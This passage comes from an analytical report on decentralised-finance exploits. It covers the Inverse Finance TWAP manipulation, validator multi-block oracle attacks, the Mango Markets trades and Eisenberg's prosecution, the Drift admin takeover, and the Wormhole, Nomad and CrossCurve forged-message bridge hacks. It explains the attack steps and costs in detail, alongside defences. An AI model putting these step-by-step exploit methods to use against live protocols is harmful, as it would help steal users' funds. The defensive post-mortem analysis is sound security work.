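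The attacker also had to borrow at once, before later blocks at a normal price diluted the average. Rekt describes the spam as repeated copies of the exploit, sent to get into the next block first. In that block the attacker called a function named sync, which made the pool add the distorted price to its running total.

One distorted block should not have been enough for the attack, because a fiftyfold price in one block raises a 150-block average by only about a third. But the oracle's price for INV was $20,926, about 57 times its fair value, so the average must have consisted almost entirely of the distorted price. Patb attributes this to a bug in the size of the averaging window, and Park and colleagues also name a window that was too short as the main cause.

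At $20,926 each, the attacker's 1,746 INV counted as $36.5 million of collateral. The attacker used it to borrow 1,588 ETH, 94 WBTC, about 4 million DOLA and 39 YFI (Yearn's token), worth $15.6 million in total. Some reports, including CertiK's *Inverse Finance 02 April 2022* (2022), give the loss as $14.5 million. The lower figure is probably what the attacker got for the tokens, since Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Attack on Inverse Finance results in a $15.6 million loss* reports that the attacker converted them into about 4,300 ETH, worth $14.5 million.

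The attacker had paid 500 ETH, nearly $1.7 million, for INV worth $644,000, so the manipulation cost about $1 million. A flash loan could not have funded the attack because it ran over two blocks, so the attacker had to have the money and risk losing much of it. With a working 30-minute window, the same purchases would have lost money, because a price a third too high would have supported a loan of less than $860,000. The attack would have needed a far larger price spike to be profitable.

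### Controlling two blocks in a row

The Inverse attacker had to hope that nobody would correct the price in time, but whoever decides which transactions go into a block can keep correcting trades out of that block. Mackinga and colleagues showed that an attacker who colludes with the producer of two consecutive blocks can manipulate a TWAP at a cost orders of magnitude lower than in previously known attacks. Under proof of work, which Ethereum used until September 2022, nobody could normally know who would produce the next block. However, they also found that miners with a very small share of the computing power could still attempt the attack by withholding blocks.

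Ethereum then switched to proof of stake, in which participants called validators lock up ETH and the protocol randomly picks one to propose each block. It picks them in advance, so validators know their turns up to 12.8 minutes ahead. ChainSecurity describes how a validator with two turns in a row can manipulate the average. In the first block, the validator distorts the pool's price with a transaction that nobody else sees beforehand. Arbitrageurs respond with trades, but the validator puts its own reversing trade at the top of the second block. The distorted price lasts 12 seconds and enters the running total, while the validator loses only the trading fees. For the spike in the 2,000,000 USDC pool, fees of 0.3 per cent come to about 135,000 USDC, compared with a loss of 20.7 million to arbitrageurs.

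ChainSecurity calculates that a validator with 0.15 per cent of all staked ETH, about $35 million in August 2022, gets two blocks in a row every 62 days on average. Controlling only the second block is enough if the attacker can pass the first transaction privately to another proposer. The attacker must own the capital and also takes some risk, because the network occasionally replaces a block it has already accepted, and an arbitrageur could then take the profit.

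Controlling two blocks in a row does little to move a geometric mean price, so an attacker needs longer runs or several short ones within the averaging window. Adams and colleagues expect a validator with 1 per cent of the stake to control three blocks in a row about once every five months, and one with 10 per cent to do so 181 times a month. They doubt that validators of that size would attack, since doing so would destroy their customers' trust. This is a reasonable guess about incentives, but the protocol does not enforce such restraint.

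### What has been observed

Researchers have measured how often one party controls consecutive blocks, but this does not measure manipulation itself. Most Ethereum proposers sell the right to assemble their block to specialist firms, called builders, through the MEV-Boost auction system. *Does multi-block MEV exist?* (Stichler, 2025) examined about 4.3 million block slots from September 2022 to May 2024. Runs of blocks by the same builder were rarer than in a simulation that assigned builders at random according to their daily market shares. The longest run was 25 slots. Builders paid more per block in longer runs, about 0.08 ETH in runs of nine compared with 0.05 ETH for single blocks, but the payment rose only slightly from one position in a run to the next. A builder who had set up a manipulation in one block should have been willing to pay far more for the next, so Stichler concludes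 that there was no sign of deliberate multi-block strategies.

The finding depends on how market shares are measured. With monthly instead of daily shares, the simulation predicts fewer long runs than actually occurred, which Stichler attributes to shifts in those shares. The data also omit about a tenth of blocks and any private deals between proposers and builders. A single attack on one lending protocol by a large validator would barely show up in such averages. The study supports the narrower claim that builders were not doing this routinely.

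*RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) examines whether validators could give themselves longer runs of consecutive blocks. Every proposed block changes the random number that determines the next schedule of proposers. A validator that holds the last k slots of a 32-slot epoch can therefore choose among 2^k possible schedules by skipping some of its turns. To represent oracle manipulation, Alpturer and colleagues add a bonus of 10 block rewards for any run of at least five blocks. A validator with 30 per cent of the stake then earns about 10 per cent more by manipulating the schedule than by behaving honestly. Without the bonus, when every block pays the same, the gain is 5 per cent. For a validator with 10 per cent of the stake, the gain is about 2 per cent with or without the bonus. The bonus and the five-block threshold are illustrative, and Alpturer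 and colleagues say that multi-block extraction is still weak on Ethereum.

Some projects acted before a real case occurred. *TWAP oracle extension to mitigate the risk of oracle manipulation under PoS* mentions that the lending protocol Euler moved several markets from TWAPs to Chainlink. Another approach would weaken the proposer's control over the block. *Multi slot MEV Prevention via FOCIL* analyses a design in which several other proposers can force transactions into a block, so an arbitrageur's trade might get in even if the attacker tries to exclude it.

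Adams and colleagues suggest limiting how far one update can move the recorded price. If each update could change the price by at most a factor of about 2.5, an attacker would have to distort 30 blocks to shift a 30-minute geometric mean by 20 per cent. They estimate that even a validator with 30 per cent of the stake would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being able to do that in a given window.

### The price of delay

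The longer the window, the more the average lags, and an outdated price can be as dangerous as a manipulated one. Suppose the true price of ETH drops suddenly from 2,000 to 1,200 USDC. Five minutes later, a 30-minute arithmetic average is still 1,867. If a lender allows loans of up to 75 per cent of collateral, anyone can buy one ETH for 1,200 USDC, deposit it, borrow 1,400 and never repay. The loan is undercollateralised even though nobody manipulated the price.

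One way to ease the trade-off is to replace the mean with a median. A spike of any height can't move the median of 150 blocks unless the attacker distorts more than half of them, so a validator with two turns in a row can't move it. The median helps less against an attacker who simply pays the arbitrageurs. On the assumptions of the table above, doubling the price in 76 blocks loses the attacker 9.2 times the pool's reserve, slightly less than the 10.4 times that a spike loses against an arithmetic mean. The median protects better against larger distortions, since a tenfold rise costs 112 times the reserve against a median and 35 times against an arithmetic mean.

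Medians are also expensive to compute on a blockchain, because the contract has to store and read back every price in the window. *Ormer* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by storing five markers, for the minimum, the maximum, the median and the two quartiles, and adjusting them as each new price arrives. To reduce the delay, a second version, MedDS, also tracks the median of a window half as long. It multiplies the average of the two medians by the ratio of the shorter window's median to the longer window's, which projects the recent trend forward.

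Bai and colleagues tested both versions on about 840,000 exchange prices from 2022 and 2023, with a window of 25 blocks, and compared the results with prices on Binance. MedDS lagged the market by 532 seconds, a TWAP by 1,049 and Chainlink by 249. The average error of MedDS was $3.94, 15.3 per cent below the TWAP's $4.65. The plain median estimator had a longer lag than the TWAP, at 1,162 seconds, and a larger error, at $4.87.

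MedDS trades some manipulation resistance for speed. When Bai and colleagues replayed a manipulation of five prices in a window of 12, the plain estimator did not move, while MedDS reacted but recovered quickly. MedDS multiplies the average of its short and long medians by the ratio of the short to the long. If an attacker doubles the short median while the long one stays at the true price, the average is 1.5 times the true price and the ratio is 2, so MedDS reports three times the true price. With exact medians, the attacker must control just over half the short window, or about a quarter of the long one. Bai and colleagues' overall score for MedDS is 75 per cent better than a TWAP's, but they count closeness to the market price as part of manipulation resistance, so the score is weak evidence of how well MedDS would resist a deliberate attack.

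### Combining several pools

An oracle can also draw on several pools that trade the same pair of tokens. Müller and colleagues asked how to weight the pools to maximize the cost of the cheapest successful attack.

To move a weighted median, an attacker has to move pools that carry at least half the total weight, and will pick the ones that are cheapest to move. Müller and colleagues proved that weights in proportion to each pool's liquidity maximise the attacker's cost, whatever the size of the distortion. If three pools with reserves of 6, 3 and 1 million USDC count equally, an attacker can quadruple the median by quadrupling the price in the two smaller pools, at a loss of 2 million. With liquidity weights, the attacker must move the largest pool and loses 3 million.

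Liquidity weights are also the best choice for a weighted mean, but only when the distortion is small. The mean is then harder to shift than the median because every pool contributes to it. Moving the liquidity-weighted mean of these three pools by 10 per cent costs an attacker about 23,000 USDC, compared with 14,000 for the median. But a single pool can move the mean by any amount. An attacker can raise it tenfold by multiplying the price in the smallest pool by 91 and leaving the other two alone, which costs 7.6 million USDC, compared with 8.9 million for the median. Ignoring the smallest pool would raise the cost of distorting the mean this far to about 10.4 million, so liquidity weights are no longer the best. Müller and colleagues give a similar counterexample and conclude that no single set of weights is best for a mean at every distortion.

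The attack on Nostra fits this pattern because its oracle blended the price from a nearly empty pool with an accurate price. A liquidity-weighted median would have ignored such a pool.

If arbitrageurs keep all the pools at the same price, the attacker has to pay to move the price against their combined liquidity under any of these rules. In the example, the attacker would lose 14.8 million USDC on a tenfold rise. Müller and colleagues leave open how quickly arbitrageurs align the pools in practice, and what it costs to keep a price distorted for many blocks while arbitrageurs try to correct it. They also take the true price as fixed, so their results don't cover a buyer who pushes the price up on every market that feeds the oracle, as happened to Mango Markets in October 2022.

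## Mango Markets and a price moved by real trades

Arbitrageurs can correct a distorted pool only while the token still trades at its normal price somewhere else. On 11 October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg bought the token MNGO on several exchanges within minutes, and its price rose on all of them. He then borrowed more than $110 million against a paper profit on Mango Markets, the Solana trading and lending platform that had issued the token. He didn't need a flash loan, and the oracle's price came from real trades.

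### Both sides of a bet

A perpetual contract is a bet with no expiry date on a token's price. For every dollar the price rises, the buyer gains a dollar per contract and the seller loses one. When the price falls, the reverse happens. Neither has to own the token. Both put down a deposit against losses, and the bet can be several times larger than the deposit. Small regular payments between buyers and sellers keep the contract's price close to the token's.

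CoinGecko, which tracks crypto prices, and Gauntlet, which models risk for lending platforms, reconstructed the trades. Eisenberg funded two Mango accounts with 5 million USDC each. One account then sold about 483 million MNGO perpetuals to the other at $0.0382 each, a position worth $18.5 million. Because he held both sides, a change in price could only move money from one of his accounts to the other.

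A few minutes later he began buying MNGO itself on exchanges such as FTX and Raydium, and the price briefly reached about $0.90, nearly 24 times its starting level. FinanceFeeds' *CFTC sues game theorist Avraham Eisenberg for $110m worth “oracle manipulation”* cites a smaller rise, just over 13-fold in 30 minutes, from the complaint by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator. Either rise was more than enough for the exploit to work. The two figures may measure different things, since a short peak on one exchange may not fully show up in a feed that combines several.

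The table shows what each account was worth on paper as the price rose, counting only the 483 million contracts and the deposits.

| MNGO price | Profit of the buying account | Balance of the selling account |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0486 | $5 million | 0 |
| $0.10 | $30 million | −$25 million |
| $0.266 | $110 million | −$105 million |
| $0.50 | $223 million | −$218 million |
| $0.90 | $416 million | −$411 million |

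Mango revalued open positions at the oracle's price and counted unrealised profit, the gain on a position that is still open, as collateral. This let traders use their gains without closing their positions. Conventional futures exchanges also credit gains on open positions, but they collect the money from the losing side, usually every day. At Mango the losing side was an account holding 5 million USDC, and a price rise of about one cent, to $0.0486, used that up. Above that price the account could not cover any further profit, but Mango still lent out other users' deposits against that profit.

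The SEC's *Avraham Eisenberg*, a notice of the US securities regulator's lawsuit, puts the withdrawals at about $116 million, effectively everything available on the platform. When the price of MNGO fell back, the profit disappeared, leaving the debt. Eisenberg proposed a settlement on Mango's governance forum and voted for it with MNGO he had taken, but too few others voted for the result to count. Under a later deal he returned $67 million and kept about $48 million, which Mango treated as a bounty for finding the flaw.

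### An accurate price and a wrong valuation

The oracle worked as its designers intended. It combined prices from several exchanges, and people on those exchanges were buying and selling MNGO at the prices it reported. Stronger signatures would only have confirmed that the reports were genuine, and a median would not have helped because Eisenberg had moved the prices on those exchanges together.

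Drawing prices from more exchanges would have made the attack more expensive. CoinGecko recommends additional oracles for this reason but concedes that someone with enough money could manipulate several feeds. For a rough estimate of how much money, suppose all the markets in MNGO together behaved like one constant-product pool. For the paper profit to cover a loan of $110 million, the price had to reach about $0.266, seven times its starting level. By the formula from the Harvest section, pushing it there would have cost Eisenberg about 1.02 times the pool's dollar reserve. Even if he also wrote off the 10 million USDC in his accounts, he would have made money unless that reserve exceeded about $98 million. *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson Regarding CFTC Action Against Market Manipulation* (Johnson, 2023) describes MNGO as thinly traded. Once an oracle covers every market where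 a token trades, adding sources doesn't help, and only a deeper market would make manipulation more expensive.

Averaging the price over time would have made the attack harder but not impossible. A 30-minute arithmetic average would have reached $0.266 after the price had stood at $0.90 for eight minutes. MNGO holders could have sold at the higher price during those eight minutes, and Eisenberg would have had to keep buying from them.

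Mango's real error was in how it used the price the oracle reported. It multiplied that price by the size of the position and lent against the result, as if someone could sell 483 million MNGO without moving the price. If a pool held $5 million and 131 million MNGO, priced at $0.0382 each, someone who sold 483 million MNGO into it would receive 5 million × 483/(131 + 483), or $3.9 million, for tokens worth $18.5 million at the quoted price. No sale, however large, could bring in more than the $5 million in the pool. A lender who may have to sell the collateral needs to know how much all of it would sell for, but the quoted price applies only to the next small trade.

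### Theft or trading

Four days after the trades, Eisenberg wrote on Twitter that he and his team had used the protocol "as designed" and believed they had acted legally, according to Blockworks' *Avi Eisenberg Faces More Charges*. DL News' *Eisenberg defence leans into ‘code is law’ in closing argument* reported that his lawyers drew on the idea at trial that whatever a blockchain program allows is permissible. Mango's contracts had approved every loan, and nobody had broken into the protocol or forged anything.

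The authorities described the same trades as a scheme. In a January 2023 complaint quoted by Blockworks, the CFTC alleged that Eisenberg inflated the value of his contracts so that he could borrow assets "that he had no intention to repay". The U.S. Department of Justice called its prosecution its first case of open-market manipulation in cryptocurrency. In 2024, after a ten-day trial in New York, a jury found him guilty of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud.

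His lawyers then moved for acquittal or a new trial. They argued, among other things, that none of his alleged criminal conduct took place in the New York district where prosecutors brought the case, according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*. In 2025 the judge, Arun Subramanian, agreed about the two commodities charges and vacated those convictions. The ruling concerned where the trial should have been held and left open whether the purchases amounted to market manipulation.

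Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he found no evidence of a false statement. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes his reasoning. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that its "borrow" function obliged anyone to repay. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" he wrote, and the button could just as well have had another label. Prosecutors had also argued that pressing the button gave the impression that Eisenberg's collateral was valuable. The judge answered that the platform had measured the collateral itself, so Eisenberg had made no false representation.

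This last point matches the technical record on the price. It is weaker as a claim about value, because Mango valued the collateral at hundreds of millions of dollars more than a sale could have raised. However, Mango had calculated that value by its own rule, and Eisenberg had not told anyone it was correct.

Prosecutors appealed, and in a brief filed on 22 December 2025 they argued that the judge had ignored evidence. They wrote that borrowing means intending to repay. Mango's user guide said that borrowers must pay interest and keep their account's "Health Ratio", its margin of safety, above zero until they had repaid the loan. Prosecutors added that fraud does not require a written contract, and that Mango's program was no different in kind from the software banks use to approve loans. People controlled it and could pause it, as they did after the trades. Because a jury had already convicted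 Eisenberg, an appeals court could restore the wire fraud verdict without a new trial. By then he was serving a four-year sentence for an unrelated offence.

The acquittal gives limited support to "code is law" because it rested on how little Mango had written down. A case involving a platform with clear repayment terms could end differently. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) places the case in a wider pattern. Manipulation through trading alone, with no false statement, is hard to prosecute, so prosecutors often look for an implied falsehood in the trader's actions. Judges have been rejecting that approach.

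Two other defendants, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, cited Eisenberg's acquittal in asking for their own after their first trial ended with a deadlocked jury, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*. The brothers, who ran an Ethereum validator, had taken $25 million from trading bots in April 2023. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them of wire fraud and money laundering in November 2026. Her decision does not bind the appeals court in Eisenberg's case.

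### Limits on what a price can buy

A lender can't stop people from buying a token, but it can limit how much a high price lets them borrow. CoinGecko and Gauntlet, which is paid to advise on such settings, recommend caps on how much of each token users may supply or borrow against. Moving a price costs money, so an attacker has no reason to do it if the caps keep the proceeds below that cost.

The pool from the Harvest section, with 2,000,000 USDC and loans of up to 75 per cent, shows how low such a cap must be. Assume the attacker can't reverse the purchases before arbitrageurs respond. If the lender limits all loans against ETH to 650,000 USDC, about a third of the pool's dollar reserve, the attack loses money however far the attacker moves the price. The attacker's best attempt is to raise the price by about two thirds, which costs 135,000 USDC in the pool and earns slightly less than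 that from the loan. A lender that accepts profits on perpetuals as collateral would need a lower cap, because a leveraged attacker has less of their own money at stake.

The lender has to cap the loan, because a cap on position size would not be enough by itself. The gain from a large price distortion grows faster than its cost, so even a small position becomes profitable if the attacker pushes the price far enough.

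The cap also restricts honest users. Once others have borrowed the 650,000 USDC, the next borrower gets nothing, however good their collateral. Traders can withdraw their money from a pool at any time, and if the lender lowers the cap to match, people with existing loans may be unable to renew them, probably while the market is falling. CoinGecko also suggests a limit per user, which would spread the available loans more widely. It admits that one person can open many accounts, as Eisenberg did when he opened two, though opening them takes time, and a platform might react before they are all open.

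Another remedy is to accept little or none of the platform's own token as collateral. Inverse Finance and Nostra also lent against their own tokens. Young projects do this to attract users, often before the token has much of a market, and then fail to tighten the limits as the amount they have to lend grows. A platform's own token is also poor collateral because bad news about the platform lowers the token's price just when lenders need to sell it. The drawback of this remedy is that supporters can no longer borrow against their tokens instead of selling them, so people have one less reason to hold them.

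Mango could also have waited to count profit as collateral until it had collected the money from the losing side. Eisenberg's selling account could have paid out at most 5 million USDC, all his own, so he would have gained nothing from any price rise beyond that amount. A simple waiting period would have protected Mango less, since he could have tried to hold the price up until the period ended.

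This delay can hurt traders who hedge. Someone who has borrowed against 100 ETH might sell perpetuals on 100 ETH as insurance. If ETH falls from $2,000 to $1,400, the collateral loses $60,000 and the perpetuals gain $60,000, so the trader is no worse off. A platform that counts the loss immediately and the gain an hour later might liquidate the trader anyway. Collecting from the losing side more often would shorten the delay, but traders would have to keep more cash on the platform to cover their losses.

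Other lenders took blunter measures after the Mango attack. Compound paused its pools for four tokens, and Aave's token holders voted to tighten its lending limits. Both steps reduced the risk of a copycat attack but also restricted borrowers who had done nothing wrong.

### Drift and a market made for the purpose

On 1 April 2026 attackers took about $285 million of the roughly $309 million held by Drift, another trading platform on Solana. Like Eisenberg, they borrowed against collateral that nobody could have sold for close to its stated value. But Drift accepted their token only after they had gained control of its settings.

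Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, traces the preparations back three weeks. The attackers issued a token called CarbonVote (CVT), put it in a Raydium pool worth about $500, and repeatedly traded it with themselves. This wash trading created a record of prices and volume without any outside buyer. Price-tracking websites eventually listed CVT at about $1.

Changing Drift's settings required signatures from two of five people. The attackers apparently tricked two of them into signing transactions by misrepresenting the contents. A signed transaction on Solana normally expires after about a minute, but these used a durable nonce, a feature that keeps a signature valid until someone submits the transaction. When Drift replaced its group of signers on 27 March, the attackers obtained new signatures within days. On 1 April they submitted the transactions and immediately became Drift's administrator,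 because Drift had set the waiting period for such changes to zero.

One more transaction listed CVT, gave it the highest possible weight as collateral, and raised Drift's withdrawal limits to about 500 trillion. The attackers deposited 785 million CVT and began withdrawing other people's money. According to an analysis by PIF Research Labs, cited in The Hacker News (2026), they emptied the main vaults in ten seconds. Drift said the attackers had not exploited any bug in its contracts.

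Accounts of the oracle differ. According to Four Pillars, the attackers used their new powers to assign CVT a price feed they controlled on Switchboard, an oracle network where anyone can easily set up a custom feed. If so, they could have reported any price they liked, and the trading history served mostly as cover. TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company quoted by The Hacker News, doesn't mention such a feed. It says a few thousand dollars of liquidity and the wash trading were enough for Drift's oracles to treat CVT as legitimate, which would mean the oracle accurately reported prices from a sham market. Both accounts could be partly true, since a custom feed might have read its price from the Raydium pool.

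A loan cap tied to market depth would have worked against either method, because a $500 pool can't support a loan of more than a few hundred dollars. But Drift's withdrawal limits were also meant to stop unusually large losses, and they failed because the attackers had the authority to raise them. Attackers have emptied several bridges similarly, by stealing or misusing the authority to sign.

Four Pillars therefore wants a delay of at least 48 hours before important settings change, and suggests that the program itself should cap the collateral weight of a newly listed token. The cap would limit the use of legitimate new tokens as collateral for a while. A delay on every change could do more harm, for instance if a team had to wait two days to switch off a broken price feed. Drift could avoid most of that harm by letting administrators tighten limits immediately and requiring a delay only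 when they loosen them.

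## Wormhole and Nomad, where forged messages passed the check

The Wormhole and Nomad bridges paid out tokens when they received reports of deposits on another blockchain, and each had a check to reject false reports. In 2022, attackers got forged reports past both checks without stealing a signing key or deceiving a signer. They took tokens worth about $320 million from Wormhole in February and $186 million from Nomad in August. They paid little more than transaction fees, whereas Avraham Eisenberg had to spend money to move a price before he could borrow against it.

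### The signature record at Wormhole

Wormhole carries tokens between Ethereum, Solana and other blockchains. Its attesters are 19 nodes called guardians. *Revisiting the Wormhole Attacks* (2022), by the security firm BlockSec, explains that each guardian verifies messages independently. Wormhole's program requires signatures from more than two thirds of the guardians, or 13 of the 19, under a formula reproduced in Kudelski Security's *Quick Analysis of the Wormhole attack* (2022).

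After the guardians sign for a deposit of ETH on Ethereum, Wormhole's program on Solana issues the same amount of wrapped ETH, which the holder can redeem for ETH.

The attack exploited the way Solana programs receive data. A Solana transaction is a list of instructions that run in order. Each instruction names a program, supplies some data and lists the accounts the program will use. Accounts can store information as well as money. The caller chooses the accounts, so the program has to check that each one is the account it needs.

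Wormhole's program relied on a signature checker built into Solana to verify the guardians' signatures. The checker ran in the previous instruction of the same transaction. To confirm that it had run, Wormhole's program read Solana's record of the transaction's instructions, kept in a special system account. If the record included a signature check with the right guardians' keys, the program marked those guardians as having signed.

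With the genuine record, this inference is sound. A bad signature would make the checking instruction fail, and Solana would cancel the whole transaction. But the caller told Wormhole's program which account held the record, and the program never compared that account's address with the address of the real system account. The attack took four steps:

1. The attacker created an account and filled it with data that looked like the record of a successful signature check.
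2. The attacker called Wormhole's verification function and listed this account in place of the system account. The program read the fake record and marked the guardians as having signed.
3. The attacker submitted a message reporting a deposit of 120,000 ETH on Ethereum. The program counted the marks, found enough of them and stored the message as verified.
4. The attacker called the function that creates wrapped tokens. It read the stored message and minted 120,000 wrapped ETH.

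Only the second step involved a faulty check. The functions in the last two steps worked as their developers intended, but they relied on the result of that check.

The new tokens were identical to honestly created ones, so the attacker could redeem them for ETH that other users had locked. CertiK's *Wormhole Bridge Exploit Incident Analysis* describes two transfers to Ethereum, of 10,000 and 80,000 ETH, and lists 93,750 ETH, worth about $252 million, in the attacker's account there. The attacker swapped the rest of the 120,000 ETH, about 26,250 ETH, for other tokens on Solana.

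The redemptions removed 93,750 ETH of backing from the bridge. The 26,250 wrapped ETH that the attacker had sold stayed in circulation unbacked, so the bridge was short by the full 120,000 ETH. Wormhole offered the attacker $10 million to return the money and got no reply. The day after the attack, Jump Trading, which CertiK describes as Wormhole's parent company, supplied ETH to replace what was stolen. Jump bore the loss, and people who held wrapped ETH could still redeem it.

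### A repair that came too late

Solana's developers already knew that the function Wormhole used to read the record was unsafe, and in October 2021 they had advised programmers to stop using it. Its replacement checks the account's address before reading it. *Missing Sysvar Account Check*, a guide to this type of bug, recommends the replacement and adds that Wormhole had caught the problem but had not updated its running program in time.

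According to Kudelski Security's timeline, Wormhole's developers wrote an update that moved the bridge to a newer version of Solana's library on 13 January 2022, and opened a request to merge it into the main code on 2 February at 17:31 UTC. The attacker minted the wrapped ETH at 18:24, 53 minutes later. Wormhole's source code was public, so the attacker may have learned of the flaw from the repair, although the timing alone doesn't prove it. A team can avoid this risk by installing a security fix before publishing it, but users can't compare the running program with its public source until the fix is published.

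BlockSec holds the maintainers of Solana's library partly responsible. They had added a warning to the code, but a developer whose program already worked had little reason to read it. BlockSec thinks maintainers should notify the whole community about such a change.

### Message roots at Nomad

Nomad checked messages differently, using a Merkle tree, which condenses any number of messages into one number called the root. Changing any message changes the root, and anyone can prove with a short calculation that a particular message went into it. An agent outside the blockchain signed each new root and posted it to a contract called Replica on the receiving chain.

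The design was optimistic, meaning that Replica accepted a posted root by default after a waiting period, during which watchers could prove that the root was fraudulent. Nomad advertised that one honest watcher was enough to keep users' money safe.

Once the period had passed, a message went through two functions. The first checked the proof that the message belonged to a root and stored the result. The second looked up this result and, if it was satisfactory, executed the message, usually releasing tokens. Replica kept the results in one table and the time from which each root was acceptable in another. Looking up an unwritten entry on Ethereum returns zero, not an error.

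BlockSec's *Attack Analysis* (2022) compares two versions of the contract. The old version stored a 1 for each proven message. The version Nomad introduced in June 2022 stored the root under which the message had been proven.

| Version | Stored for a proven message | Found for an unknown message | Condition for executing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 | 0 | The stored value is 1 |
| New | The message's root | 0 | The stored value is an acceptable root |

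BlockSec considers the change reasonable in itself, since a message proven under an acceptable root is ready to execute. But Replica already treated zero as an acceptable root. Nomad had to approve an initial root when it set up the contract, and it chose zero. Replica recorded the time from which this root was acceptable as 1. Ethereum counts time in seconds from the start of 1970, so that time had already passed when the contract was set up.

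Accepting zero as a root did no harm in the old version. No real tree has a root of zero, and the contract rejected unknown messages because their stored value was not 1. The new version looked up an unknown message, found zero, and checked whether zero was an acceptable root. Since it was, the contract executed the message.

Accounts of the hack differ on which change caused it. In *Hack Analysis*, gmhacker.eth blames an upgrade on 21 April 2022 that passed zero as the approved root. Nomad, quoted by Behnke (2022) in *The Nomad Bridge Hack*, blames the upgrade of 21 June. According to BlockSec's comparison, the April approval of zero became dangerous only when the June code gave it a new meaning. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives the same explanation in its *Complaint* against Nomad's operator. A reviewer who read only the new code could easily have missed the problem, because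 the approved zero was already in the contract's storage.

### A theft that anyone could copy

The thefts began on 1 August 2022 at 21:32 UTC, when four transactions in the same block each took 100 WBTC, worth about $2.3 million. BlockSec found that the bridge had accepted an unproven message about two days earlier, so the flaw had been visible on the public blockchain since then.

Replica marked every executed message as processed, which stopped anyone from submitting an identical message. But the recipient's address was part of the message, so changing the address created a new message, and the contract accepted any new message. People who didn't understand the flaw could copy the data from a successful theft, replace the address with their own and send it.

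Hundreds did so. Behnke counts 960 transactions containing 1,175 withdrawals and reports that the bridge's holdings fell from $190.7 million to $1,794 within hours. Many wallets received exactly $202,440 in USDC, presumably because their owners had copied a message without changing the amount.

Some of the people who joined in were "white hat" hackers, who took tokens to keep them from thieves and later returned them. According to the FTC, Nomad recovered about $37.5 million of the $186 million, and its users lost more than $100 million. Unlike Wormhole, Nomad had no owner that covered the loss.

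### Checking a sign of verification

In both attacks, the code that paid out checked only for evidence that the message had already been verified, and the attacker could supply that evidence. At Wormhole, the evidence was a record in an account, and the attacker supplied a false one. At Nomad, it was an acceptable root in a table, which the attacker got by sending a message that had no entry there.

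Contracts normally divide verification into steps so that they can store a result and use it later. The later step is safe only if nobody but the real verifier can produce the sign that verification succeeded, and if a missing sign counts as a failure. Wormhole's repair meets the first condition by confirming the address of the account. Nomad could have met the second by refusing zero as a root or by keeping the old version's explicit mark.

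Neither flaw was hard to see once someone looked in the right place, but at Nomad few people had. The security firm Quantstamp audited the bridge in June 2022, but Nomad added the faulty code after the audit had begun. In *You Could Have Found the Nomad Hack*, Tong compared the audited code with the running code and found that auditors had reviewed only 18.6 per cent of the file containing Replica. According to the FTC, Nomad wrote the new code in response to a security audit, so an attempt to improve security may have introduced the flaw.

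Tong also reports that 15 of the 20 largest hacks on a well-known list involved unaudited code. This is weaker evidence for audits than it appears, because it doesn't include the share of all code in use that was unaudited. Tong's employer, Zellic, sells audits. The comparison for Nomad is more convincing because it identifies the functions that failed.

The FTC alleges that Nomad mostly tested whether its contracts accepted valid messages and did not test whether they rejected certain invalid ones. An ordinary test that submitted an unproven message would also have exposed the flaw, provided the test contract started with zero as an approved root, as the real one did.

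### The case against Nomad's operator

In December 2025 the FTC announced action against Illusory Systems, the Utah company that does business as Nomad. It accused the company of unfair security practices and of misleading users by advertising a "security-first" service.

According to the complaint, Nomad had no automatic system for detecting unusual transactions and first heard of the attack from a social media user. Its lead engineers initially debated whether screenshots of the attack were fake. The response then depended on an engineer who was on a plane, exchanging pieces of code with a colleague by chat. The bridge was empty by the time the company shut it down.

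The FTC also faults Nomad for having no "kill switch" that could stop the bridge immediately. The company had written on one of its marketing pages about the "absurdity of letting $100M exit in one transaction without any circuit breakers."

The settlement proposed in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* would require Illusory Systems to run a security programme, have an outside assessor review it every two years, and return to users whatever remained of the recovered $37.5 million. The company would also need a quick way to pause or limit any system that makes irreversible transfers, unless it certified under oath that this was technically infeasible. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The commissioners voted 2–0 to accept the proposed complaint and order for public comment.

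Four industry groups, including the Blockchain Association and the DeFi Education Fund, objected to part of the complaint. They argue in *In re* (2026) that the FTC should not treat kill switches as a basic duty. Someone must hold the authority to use the switch, and attackers can steal that authority or coerce its holder. Many projects avoid such powers on purpose.

The theft from Drift supports their concern, because the attackers used an administrator's powers. But a key that can only pause a bridge can't send tokens anywhere. Whoever steals it can freeze users' money, which is much less harmful than taking it. The groups also acknowledge in a footnote that many developers already build pauses that don't depend on a central authority, which makes it harder to argue that a decentralised bridge can't have one.

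A pause would probably have saved much of the money at Nomad, where the theft lasted for hours. It would have helped less at Wormhole, where 80,000 ETH left the bridge four minutes after the attacker minted the tokens, according to Kudelski Security's timeline.

### The same fault in 2026

On 1 February 2026, almost exactly four years after the Wormhole attack, someone used forged messages to take tokens from CrossCurve, a bridge and exchange. The Block's *CrossCurve bridge exploited for approximately $3 million across multiple chains* (2026) quotes the security expert Taylor Monahan as saying "I cannot believe nothing has changed in four years" and compares the flaw to Nomad's.

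CrossCurve sent its messages through several independent services, including Axelar and LayerZero, and stated in its documentation that several of them were very unlikely to be hacked at the same time. According to the security company Cantina, this did not help because CrossCurve's receiving contract for Axelar included code from Axelar's library that gave it two entry points, only one of which checked that a message was approved. The normal entry point used Axelar's gateway contract to check that Axelar's signers had approved the message, but the express one checked only that nobody had used the message's identifier before.

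CrossCurve's own code then checked whether the message claimed to come from a registered sender on a registered blockchain. The attacker looked up a registered pair on a public list and entered it. This check was even weaker than Wormhole's, where the attacker had to fabricate evidence of a signature check.

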